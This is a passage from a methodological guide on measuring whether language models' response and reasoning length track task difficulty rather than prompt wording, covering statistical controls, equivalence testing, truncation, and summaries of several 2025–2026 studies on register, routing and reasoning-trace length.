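An effect of register should also exceed the effect of ordinary rewording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer on 14.9% of the questions, and merely paraphrasing one sentence changed it on 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first isn't evidence of gender bias on its own. The paper also reanalyses an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to demographic and stylistic cues, and only 5 of its 120 tests remained significant against the paraphrase baseline. The same method still detected gender bias when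 models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

For paired prompts, the second plain paraphrase serves as this control. If responses to it are 1.1 times as long as responses to the original plain version, and responses to the ornate version are 1.73 times as long, then dividing 1.73 by 1.1 leaves a factor of about 1.57 to attribute to the register. Yang and colleagues make their paraphrase change as much text as the targeted edit does. Ornate versions usually replace nearly every word, so the second paraphrase should too.

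*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against removing noise by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs, which averaging the runs would reduce, into variation between questions, which would remain. In the paper's true/false example, lowering the temperature to zero triples the minimum variance a tester could reach.

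### Confidence intervals

Ten runs of one prompt all share the quirks of one problem, so treating them as independent evidence about wording makes the confidence interval too narrow. Miller shows how large the error can be with DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large for Anthropic's models.

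A *bootstrap* that resamples whole items avoids this. For a test with 100 easy and 100 hard problems, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 easy problems at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and do the same for the hard ones.
2. For each problem drawn, keep all its versions and all their runs together.
3. Calculate the wording ratios, the difficulty ratios and the share from this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

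In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use 5,000 such draws for each level of their medical benchmark. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for the 44% share, which is one estimate divided by another. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates confidence intervals and runs significance tests from a table of per-item results.

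Problems generated from the same template are not independent either. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) handles this by drawing templates first and then items within each template. It had only three or four groups of templates, too few for a reliable interval, so it also reports item-level intervals. Filling three pairs of templates with 500 sets of numbers has the same limitation, because the results still rest on only three contrasts in wording.

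Resampling items also assumes that the tester wants to generalise to similar problems. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work of Keller and colleagues, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. The interval for the wider set is larger because it includes the chance variation in which questions the benchmark contains. Claims about how a model responds to wording are nearly always about the wider set.

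### Outputs cut off at a token limit

Most tests cap the number of output tokens, and a response that reaches the cap stops there. Its recorded length is only a lower limit on what the model would have written. The cap shortens responses most in the group with the longest ones, so both wording and difficulty appear to matter less than they do.

In the example, suppose every response to a hard ornate prompt would be 720 tokens long but the limit is 600. The wording ratio on hard problems falls from 1.5 to 1.25, the difficulty ratio in ornate wording falls from 3 to 2.5, and the estimate of δ moves from −0.29 to −0.47. The tester would wrongly conclude that the model largely ignores wording on hard problems, because the limit hid part of wording's effect.

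Dropping the cut-off responses doesn't help, because it removes the longest ones. The best remedy is a limit so high that almost no response reaches it. The tester should also report what share of responses reached the limit in each of the four groups, because even if the overall share is small, most of the cut-off responses may be in one group. If fewer than half of a prompt's runs reach the limit, the prompt's median length is still correct. If half or more do, a *censored regression* can treat each cut-off run as "at least 600 tokens" instead of "600 tokens", though its results depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

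When the trace and the visible answer share one limit, a long trace can leave the answer short or empty. The tester should mark that answer as cut off so that it isn't mistaken for a deliberately concise one.

### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting and on how much the log wording ratio varies from pair to pair. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the formula is

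pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ (log of the effect)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and SD is the standard deviation of the log wording ratio. For an effect of 10%, the log of 1.10 is 0.0953, and with an SD of 0.6 the formula gives about 310 pairs. A 50% effect would need about 17, though the formula is only approximate with so few pairs.

Running each prompt more than once can reduce the SD. Miller gives a version of the formula that splits the variance into real differences between problems and noise between runs, and only the noise shrinks with more runs. Suppose the true log wording ratio has a standard deviation of 0.30 between problems, and the log length has a standard deviation of 0.37 between runs. With one run of each prompt, the combined SD is 0.6.

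| Runs per prompt | SD of the log wording ratio | Pairs needed | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | about 310 | about 620 |
| 5 | 0.38 | about 125 | about 1,250 |
| 10 | 0.34 | about 100 | about 2,000 |

With more runs per prompt, a test needs fewer pairs but more responses in total. Since people have to check every pair by hand and responses are often cheap to generate, five runs may be a good compromise. A test with one run per prompt also can't provide a resampling baseline. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, noise between runs usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several runs helps considerably. This finding is for scores such as accuracy, and the balance between the two kinds of noise could differ for length.

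The SD of 0.6 is an assumption, and published figures for the noise between runs differ widely. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 16 times on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from 2024. Lengths typically deviated from a prompt's median by 11.5% to 18.2%, depending on the model and the type of task. *Scheduling LLM Inference* examined chat prompts and found that the standard deviation of length averaged 1.09 times the mean. If lengths were log-normal and wording affected every problem equally, a test with one run per prompt would need about 60 pairs at a typical deviation of 15%, and about 1,350 at the noise level of the chat prompts. A pilot with 20 or 30 pairs and several runs of each will give a better estimate for the model being tested.

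Detecting a difference between two wording ratios takes more data. To test whether ornate wording has a 10% larger effect on easy problems than on hard ones, with the same SD of 0.6, a tester needs about 620 pairs at each level. When a small study reports no interaction between wording and difficulty, it usually had too few pairs to detect one.

### Showing that wording has no effect

The second condition of proportionality requires that wording makes no difference, and an ordinary significance test can't establish that. A non-significant result may mean that wording has no effect or that the test was too small to detect an effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that psychologists regularly confuse these two cases. Data can't show that an effect is exactly zero, only that it is too small to matter.

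An *equivalence test* checks whether the difference between two wordings is negligible. Before collecting data, the tester sets bounds on what counts as negligible, such as a wording ratio between 0.91 and 1.10, which are equally far from zero on the log scale. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a ratio at or below the lower bound and one at or above the upper bound. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can call the two wordings equivalent within those bounds. In practice, the tester can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between them.

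Equivalence and significance are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. These invented results all use an SD of 0.6 and the bounds 0.91 and 1.10:

| Pairs | Wording ratio | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 1.02 | 0.97–1.08 | 0.96–1.09 | No effect detected, and any effect is negligible |
| 340 | 1.20 | 1.14–1.27 | 1.13–1.28 | Wording has an effect, and it is not negligible |
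| 2,000 | 1.05 | 1.03–1.07 | 1.02–1.08 | Wording has an effect, but it is negligible |
| 50 | 1.10 | 0.96–1.26 | 0.93–1.30 | Undetermined |

A tester who looked only at significance would report "no effect" in both the first and last cases, although the last is compatible with a 26% increase.

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, found differences that were detectable but negligible. It set the equivalence bounds at 10 percentage points of accuracy, and all 12 models that scored well enough to include were equivalent in the two languages. Four of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1, still showed statistically significant differences, but none above 4.8 points.

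Lakens's formula gives about 340 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10%, if the SD is 0.6 and the true effect is exactly zero. If ornate wording lengthens responses by 3%, the test needs more pairs. The tester should also test easy and hard problems separately, since opposite effects at the two levels could cancel out.

Wider bounds need far fewer pairs, but they tolerate larger differences in length. Drug regulators have long used a ratio scale for a similar purpose. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Industry*, a generic drug usually counts as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of geometric means lies between 80% and 125%. Applied to response length, those bounds would need only about 62 pairs, but a model could pass while writing almost a quarter more whenever a question sounds learned.

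The bounds need a justification based on the measurement or its use. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets its margin at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is only about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. For response length, the bounds could come from the extra cost a provider would accept or the extra reading time users would notice.

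*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) illustrates two mistakes. It used 5 percentage points both as the margin for equivalence and as the threshold for a real effect, so the two conclusions could overlap. It also had results for 5,000 individual problems but did not record which results from the two conditions belonged to the same problem, so the test had to rely on three averages per condition. Saving a problem identifier, a version label and a run number with every response would have prevented the second mistake.

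## What experiments on wording have found

The ideal experiment would give current models easy and hard problems, each in plain and ornate wording, and measure the length, structure and machinery of the responses. Five studies from 2026 each cover part of this. None of them varies both wording and difficulty while measuring response size, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether responses fit the difficulty of the task.

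### Register and the visible answer

Van Koevering and Field compared the answers to hedged and direct versions of 427 real writing requests. In one hedged version, a student asks, "Could you perhaps guide me on how to write an email to our professor". The direct version is "I need to email my professor about an issue with my homework grade." The direct versions tended to draw more formal and less readable answers.

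The differences were small. This table shows GPT-4's averages from a follow-up experiment in which each prompt also gave a name to sign off with. The gender of the name had no significant effect, so the averages combine women's and men's names.

| Document | Words, hedged | Words, direct | Length ratio (direct ÷ hedged) | School grade, hedged | School grade, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 201 | 212 | 1.05 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
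| Job application | 284 | 284 | 1.00 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Resignation letter | 259 | 262 | 1.01 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The differences in grade level were significant for emails and job applications, but they were less than half a school year. None of the differences in length was significant. In the main experiment, however, GPT-4 wrote significantly longer emails for the direct versions, so a small effect on email length is plausible. The sample had only 27 resignation letters, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

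Van Koevering and Field conclude that a model simply copying the prompt's style cannot account for these differences. They predicted each property of the answer from the same property of the prompt, and the prompt explained at most 34% of the variance in the complexity of the answers.

The 34% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is a share of all the variation among answers, much of which comes from people asking for different letters. The two wordings may account for only a small part of that variation, and mirroring could explain all of that part. The figure also comes from the number of distinct words in job applications. Prompts with more distinct words got answers with more in that case, but answers with fewer for emails and resignation letters.

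A better argument against simple copying is that the models did not imitate every feature. Politeness markers were 7 to 60 times as dense in the hedged prompts, yet GPT-4's answers to the two versions did not differ significantly in politeness. The prompts differed in formality by 15 points on a standard scale, but GPT-4's emails differed by only about 3. Longer prompts also got shorter answers in all three kinds of document, the opposite of what copying would produce.

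Some of the effect may come from rewording that changed the task. "Guide me on how to write an email" asks for advice, while the original asked for help writing the email itself. Another hedged prompt begins "Let's compose an email together", and the model offered to help and gave a basic structure before it wrote the draft. Human raters compared each rewrite with its original, so they did not directly check whether the hedged and direct versions matched each other.

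Raters also found the hedged prompts less realistic, scoring them 3.35 on average on a five-point scale, against 4.33 for the direct prompts and 4.37 for real ones. A model may therefore have reacted to the unnatural wording instead of the register. The experiment also had no second direct paraphrase to show how much ordinary rewording changes an answer.

The experiment therefore suggests that wording changed the style of letters slightly and their length little or not at all. It tests only the second condition of proportionality, because it did not vary the difficulty of the letters. The four models, from 2023 and 2024, do not produce a separate reasoning trace.

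#### Technical and plain medical questions

The wording in *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the contrast between ornate and plain. The researchers took names of treatments and conditions from Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize medical trials, and put them into templates such as "Does X work for Y?" A small Qwen3 model then rewrote the names at about a fifth-grade reading level. The researchers, who included a physician, edited more than a third of the rewritten treatment names by hand. On a jargon scale from 1 to 6, the median score was 4.52 for the technical questions and 3.83 for the plain ones.

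Eight models from 2024 or 2025 answered the questions, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt contained the summaries of the relevant trials, so a model had the same evidence however the question was worded. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each answer by whether it implied that the treatment raised the medical outcome, lowered it, made no difference or had an uncertain effect. Yun and colleagues used these classifications to calculate how often two answers agreed.

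| Register | Same question asked twice | Positive and negative versions ("Does X work?" and "Does X not work?") |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Plain | 75.5% | 71.9% |

The middle column is a resampling baseline, where two answers to the identical question disagreed about a quarter of the time. Negative phrasing lowered agreement by about four points further. Register did not significantly change agreement or the effect of negative phrasing.

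Yun and colleagues compared each answer only with others in the same register. They found that answers to technical and plain questions are about equally stable, but they did not test whether a technical question and its plain version lead to the same conclusion.

The study also can't show whether technical wording makes answers longer, because every prompt asked for a 150-word answer. Its appendix compares the jargon in answers to technical and plain questions, but only in a box plot, without averages or a significance test.

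Some pairs would also fail a strict equivalence check. For example, "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?", which no longer specifies the treatment. Here the trial summaries identify it, but without them a model might need a longer answer to cover several treatments.

### Difficulty guessed from the text

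A *router* is a program that sends each question to one of several models, usually to save money by giving easy questions to cheap models. Some routers estimate difficulty from surface features such as length. This is the simplest way to mistake wording for difficulty, and because the rule is known, a tester can trace every mistake to its cause.

Koul (2026) built several such routers in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*. The length router uses two cutoffs, which divide a set of standard English texts into thirds by token count. It sends any text below the lower cutoff to a weak model, any text above the upper cutoff to a strong one, and the rest to a model in between. Other routers use the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the Gunning fog index, or how deeply phrases nest within a sentence.

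The main test used 37,704 sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. A second test used 279 factual questions, which a program had converted from standard English into African American English and Indian English. For some of the rules, the table shows how often the non-standard version went to a weaker or stronger model than the standard version.

| Routing rule | Text | Sent to a weaker model | Sent to a stronger model |
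|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Learner sentences | 1,272 | 474 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | Learner sentences | 1,147 | 2,194 |
| Length | African American English questions | 68 | 42 |
| Length | Indian English questions | 101 | 34 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | Indian English questions | 11 | 51 |

The length rule underestimates difficulty in these varieties because they often leave out small grammatical words. For example, "when did X air" becomes "when X air", which is shorter but no easier to answer. The Flesch-Kincaid rule overestimates the difficulty of learners' sentences partly because learners leave out punctuation. If a missing full stop joins two eight-word sentences into one sixteen-word sentence, the formula adds about three school grades, although the words are the same.

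On the learner sentences, the length rule chose a different model for fewer than 5% of pairs. On the factual questions, it chose a different model for 39% of the African American English versions and 48% of the Indian English ones. These questions are nearly all the same length, so the boundaries between the thirds are close together, and dropping one word can move a question into a different third. How often a router makes this error therefore depends heavily on what people send it.

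Koul did not test ornate wording, but both rules would rate the ornate version of the earlier counting problem as harder than the plain one. The ornate version is about twice as long, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade is about 15 instead of 2. A router that combined the two rules would therefore still make the error.

The routing did not significantly reduce accuracy. The router chose among Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus. When the African American English questions went to the models the router chose for them, 43.0% of the answers were correct, compared with 42.3% when they went to the models it would have chosen for the standard versions. For Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%. Koul suggests that this may be because the questions are so similar in length that chance largely determines whether a rerouted question needs a strong model.

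The models themselves had a larger effect. Claude Opus answered 60.2% of the standard questions correctly, 52.3% of the African American English versions and 48.4% of the Indian English ones. Claude Opus had also screened the questions, removing any whose meaning had changed in the conversion. Questions that a model judges equivalent can evidently still differ in difficulty for it, although part of the gap may come from unnatural sentences that the conversion program produced.

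These results show that some text features can make a task look harder than it is, and others can make it look easier. They do not show that language models use such features to decide how much to write. A router follows a rule fixed in advance, but nobody sets an explicit rule for how long a model reasons.

### Reasoning length on unchanged problems

To find out how wording affects reasoning, a tester has to measure the reasoning trace. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) measured GPT-5.4's traces on ordering puzzles. Each puzzle lists in shuffled order who stands directly in front of whom, then asks a yes/no question about the people at the two ends of the line.

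In the original prompts, every comparison uses "in front of". In the equivalent prompts, some comparisons use "behind" instead, so "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and the list is in a new random order. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts at each of nine lengths. In a separate set of 200 pairs, each line had 2,048 people. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens at three effort settings, which control how much the model reasons.

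| Effort | 4–1,024 people: original | Equivalent | Ratio | 2,048 people: original | Equivalent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,014 | 1,545 | 1.52 | 3,623 | 910 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 1,641 | 2,718 | 1.66 | 10,230 | 7,412 | 0.72 |
| High | 2,052 | 3,455 | 1.68 | 15,130 | 16,641 | 1.10 |

GPT-5.4 used 52% to 68% more reasoning on the equivalent prompts than on the original ones, for lines of up to 1,024 people. Accuracy was almost the same for both versions (at medium effort, for example, 99.4% on the original prompts and 98.8% on the equivalent ones), so failed attempts don't explain the difference.

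On lines of 2,048 people, the model reasoned much less about the equivalent prompts than about the originals at low effort. Its accuracy on them was 53.0%, close to guessing on a yes/no question, which suggests that it gave up on many of them. At high effort, it used 10% more tokens on the equivalent prompts than on the originals but got only 65.0% right, against 94.0% for the originals. The 2,048-person prompts also used a different mix of presentations, so the reversal can't be attributed to the length of the line alone.

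The result shows that logically equivalent prompts do not always get equal amounts of reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of the extra reasoning was necessary. Each person at the end of a line appears in only one comparison, so a solver who notices this can answer from that comparison alone, however long the line is. Reversing it adds one small step. A solver who instead rebuilds the whole line has to convert every reversed comparison, and could reasonably use hundreds of extra tokens.

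Other results from Jiang and Zhai suggest that rephrasing did make the puzzles harder for some models. With reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, shuffling the list alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Reversing all the comparisons as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2.

Swapping everyday words also changed accuracy. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind" in the original prompts, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half. Neither pair of words is more scholarly, so these changes come from phrasing rather than register.

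#### Irrelevant text before the problem

Text unrelated to the problem can also change how long a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave five reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 the same problems alone and in three other settings. In the first, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. In the second, the model had already solved an unrelated problem in the same conversation. In the third, one message contained two independent problems, and the paper halved the reasoning token count to get an average per problem.

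These are the results with Shakespeare on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems:

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Ratio | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 0.57 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 0.68 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 0.49 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
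| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 0.86 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 0.79 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

Every model reasoned less about the same problems when text from Shakespeare was added. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs gave similar results for the two models tested, so the subject of the added text doesn't seem to matter much. The effect of an earlier problem in the conversation varied more. It cut Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning by 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, but made Kimi K2's reasoning about 3% longer on the olympiad problems.

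Most of the lost reasoning came after the models had already found an answer, so they mainly did less checking. On 500 problems from MATH, Qwen3-32B first stated a candidate answer after 797 tokens when given the problem alone, and after 698 tokens when a passage of Shakespeare came before the problem. The reasoning after that point fell from 2,624 tokens to 1,677.

To confirm that the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. The model finished its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The trace up to that point was the same in both cases, so its content can't explain the difference.

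A shortened trace can fit the problem better or worse. With an earlier problem in the conversation, Gemini 3 Flash used about a quarter of its usual reasoning on the science questions, and its accuracy barely changed (89.6% to 88.7%), so most of the reasoning it did when given the questions alone added very little. With Shakespeare placed before the same questions, gpt-oss-120b used about a third of its usual reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

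In a closer test of 30 olympiad problems, each run 50 times per setting, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. Shorter reasoning on easy problems may remove only unnecessary checks. The paper reports accuracy but not token counts at each level of difficulty, so it doesn't show whether the models reduced their reasoning more on easy or hard problems.

Telling the models to work harder had a much smaller effect. One prompt was to use "Absolute maximum" effort, take no shortcuts, and write out every step and rejected hypothesis. On isolated olympiad problems, it lengthened the reasoning of Gemma 4 31B by 15% and of gpt-oss-120b by 14%, and left Qwen3.5-27B's unchanged. When the problems followed Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b still reasoned 51% less than on isolated problems, the same reduction as without the prompt.

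A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. If a tester gives a model two paired prompts in one conversation, the second response may be shorter only because it came second. Each prompt therefore needs a new conversation, with the same system instructions and nothing else before it. The result is also another reason not to lengthen a plain prompt with irrelevant text.

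### Comparing the effects

The changes in response length range from almost nothing to a factor of four. Each ratio below is one average length divided by another, not a geometric mean.

| Change to the prompt | What the study measured | Ratio of response sizes | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instead of hedged wording | GPT-4's letters | 1.00–1.05 | Van Koevering and Field |
| Demand for maximum effort | Traces of three models | 1.00–1.15 | Rodionov and colleagues |
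| Some comparisons reversed, up to 1,024 people | GPT-5.4's traces | 1.52–1.68 | Jiang and Zhai |
| 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare first | Traces of five models on two benchmarks | 0.34–0.86 | Rodionov and colleagues |
| One unrelated problem earlier in the conversation | Traces of five models on two benchmarks | 0.26–1.03 | Rodionov and colleagues |

The studies show that reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 can change the length of their traces by half or more on the same problem. The strict form of the second condition, that only difficulty affects response size, is therefore false for these models.

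There is much less evidence that scholarly wording makes responses longer. The only ratio in the table that comes from a change of register is the closest to 1, but it describes letters by GPT-4, an old model without a reasoning trace, and it concerns direct wording, which is different from ornate wording. The large effects are all in traces, and none of these studies measured traces under two registers. They therefore don't show whether a 2026 model would reason longer when asked for the "cardinality" of a family of subsets than when asked for the number of ways to pick two people.

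The larger effects also show why a single wording ratio would not be enough. A tester who tried only one size of ordering puzzle at one effort setting could have concluded either that rephrasing lengthens GPT-5.4's reasoning or that it shortens it, depending on the size and setting.

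## Running a difficulty-graded benchmark and reading the curve

A *difficulty-graded benchmark* is a set of tasks ordered by a stated measure of difficulty. It tests the first condition of proportionality, that response complexity rises with difficulty when the wording stays the same. The tester runs a model on every level and plots response size against difficulty. Several things besides difficulty can change the shape of the curve.

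### Setting up the levels

All the difficulty levels should use the same type of task, because a step in one task may be much harder for a model than a step in another. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

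Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. If a tester plotted both puzzles on one curve by number of moves, the failures would appear at the easy end.

Prompt length should also stay constant, which is difficult because adding steps to a problem usually adds words. One solution is to put the same list in every prompt. For example, each prompt can show five objects in a row, list 32 swaps, and ask for the order after swap 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The prompt and the answer stay the same length, and only the number of swaps to follow changes. But the easy versions then contain swaps the model can ignore, so the tester can also run versions that list only the necessary swaps. If both curves have the same shape, neither the prompt length nor the unused swaps can explain that shape.

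The form of the answer matters for the same reason. A Tower of Hanoi solution has at least 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight. Shojaee and colleagues told the models to list every move, both in the answer and in any possible solution they explored in their reasoning. The trace therefore had to get longer with each added disk, even if finding the solution took no more work. A task with a short answer, such as the order of five objects, avoids this problem.

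Doubling the number of steps from level to level covers a wide range with few levels. At least one level should be trivial, because padding is easiest to see there, and at least one should be too hard for the model to solve reliably, because it may stop working through the problem there. Each level also needs several different problems, with several runs of each. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples for each model and puzzle size, but their Tower of Hanoi always starts with every disk on the first peg, so it has only one problem per size. For that puzzle, the 25 samples show how much a model's responses vary between runs but not between problems.

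### Separating correct, incorrect and truncated runs

A model's average response length can rise with difficulty even if the model doesn't adapt to difficulty. Suppose its correct runs always take 1,000 tokens and its incorrect runs always take 3,000. If it fails 10% of the time at the easiest level and 80% of the time at the hardest, its average rises from 1,200 tokens to 2,600 only because more runs fail. The tester should therefore plot correct and incorrect runs separately and report how many there are of each at every level.

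Truncated runs, which hit the token limit before finishing, belong in a separate group. Dropping them can make a rising curve appear to fall. Suppose half the runs at the hardest level would take 10,000 tokens and half 40,000, for an average of 25,000. With a limit of 32,000, dropping the truncated runs leaves an average of 10,000. If the level below averages 15,000, the plot shows a drop where the model wrote more.

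*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed for such a split. The researchers generated 20 responses per question with each of four open reasoning models, then divided the questions into thirds by how often the model answered them correctly. These are the average thinking tokens, in thousands, on 90 math competition problems. The ratios are calculated from the rounded averages.

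| Model | All runs: easy third | Hard third | Ratio | Correct runs: easy third | Hard third | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 5.7 | 16.6 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.3 | 15.7 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4 | 22.3 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 19.1 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 23.0 | 1.8 |

All four models wrote more on the hard problems, even counting only correct runs, but for three of them the increase was clearly smaller among correct runs. Incorrect runs were longer on average and made up most of the runs on the hard third of problems. The averages imply that only about 5% of the Nemotron model's runs on hard problems were correct.

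These ratios are uncertain. The difficulty groups come from the same runs as the lengths, which can exaggerate the link between them. The analysis also leaves out runs that didn't finish within 32,768 tokens, which has the opposite effect. DeepSeek-R1's incorrect runs on hard problems averaged 31,700 tokens, just below that limit, so many longer runs are probably missing.

On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the same models used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens on the hard third as on the easy third. Correct runs on those hard questions were no shorter than incorrect ones, so a long run is not always a sign of failure.

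The relation between length and accuracy can also reverse within a single question. Hassid and colleagues compared the shortest and longest of the 20 responses to each mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1's shortest responses were correct 83.3% of the time and its longest 58.9%. Harder problems got longer responses, but among responses to the same problem, longer ones were more likely to be wrong. A tester who correlates length with accuracy across all the runs mixes these two effects.

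### Rising, flat and falling curves

The shape of the curve is easier to interpret alongside the model's accuracy at each level.

| Curve | If accuracy stays high | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | The model writes more as the work grows | The model writes more but not effectively, or failed runs are longer |
| Flat | The levels may be equally easy for the model, or it pads the easy ones | The model doesn't write more where it fails, or more writing wouldn't help |
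| Rising, then falling | The model may have found a shortcut for large problems | The model may be giving up, or the tester may have dropped truncated runs |

The steepness of a rising curve also matters. If both axes are logarithmic, a slope of 1 means that doubling the number of steps doubles the response length. If a model's responses grow from 200 tokens at 4 steps to 800 at 32, the slope is 0.67, because the length doubles twice while the number of steps doubles three times.

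A fixed preamble can make the slope shallow even when the model writes as much per step on hard problems as on easy ones. Suppose a model opens every response with 500 tokens of preamble and then writes 20 tokens per step. It uses 580 tokens at 4 steps and 1,140 at 32, a log-log slope of only 0.32. On ordinary axes, its curve is a straight line that starts at 500 tokens, which makes the preamble easy to spot.

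A flat curve can be appropriate if the difficulty lies in noticing something. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a problem that asks which building hosted a meeting mentioned in a letter. The letter is dated October 1955 but has a ZIP code in its letterhead, and ZIP codes only came into use in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. A solver who notices the mismatch can answer in two sentences, while one who doesn't may write pages about the building.

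#### Growth with calibrated difficulty

GIM is a benchmark of 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning at once but little specialist knowledge. Patel and colleagues used item response theory to estimate each problem's difficulty from the scores of 53 test configurations, nearly all of which paired a model, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a thinking level. Average tokens per problem grew roughly exponentially with difficulty, so each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the average by about the same factor.

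This is good evidence that token use rises with difficulty across recent models, but weaker evidence about how well responses fit the work, because the difficulty scale doesn't measure the number of steps a problem requires. If the work required also grows exponentially along the scale, a well-fitted model should produce an exponential rise in tokens. If the work grows more slowly, the same curve shows increasing waste.

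The token counts also include the prompt. GIM has 150 problems with images and 79 with PDF files, which can add many input tokens. If harder problems have longer prompts, part of the rise would remain even if every response had the same length. Patel and colleagues also claim that essentially every model writes longer reasoning for harder problems. The average over all configurations can't confirm this, since a few models with very long traces could dominate the average.

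At the upper end, the curve mostly describes failed attempts. The best configuration has an ability of about 1.6 on the difficulty scale, while the middle 90% of the problems range from −3.3 to 10.3. Every configuration fails the problems above 5. Some of the settings with the most thinking also returned nothing usable in 8–13% of attempts, partly because long reasoning hit time or length limits. The real curve may therefore be steeper at the top than the published one.

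### Why a rank correlation hides excess on easy tasks

Researchers often reduce the curve to a *Spearman correlation*, which compares the order of two sets of numbers and ignores their size. It is 1 if the longer response always belongs to the harder task, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. These invented figures show what it misses:

| Steps | Tokens needed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
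| 1 | 10 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 1,010 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 1,020 |
| 8 | 80 | 95 | 1,030 |
| 16 | 160 | 190 | 1,040 |

Both models' response lengths have a Spearman correlation of 1 with difficulty. Model A always writes about a fifth more than it needs to. Model B writes 100 times what it needs to on the easiest task and 6.5 times on the hardest.

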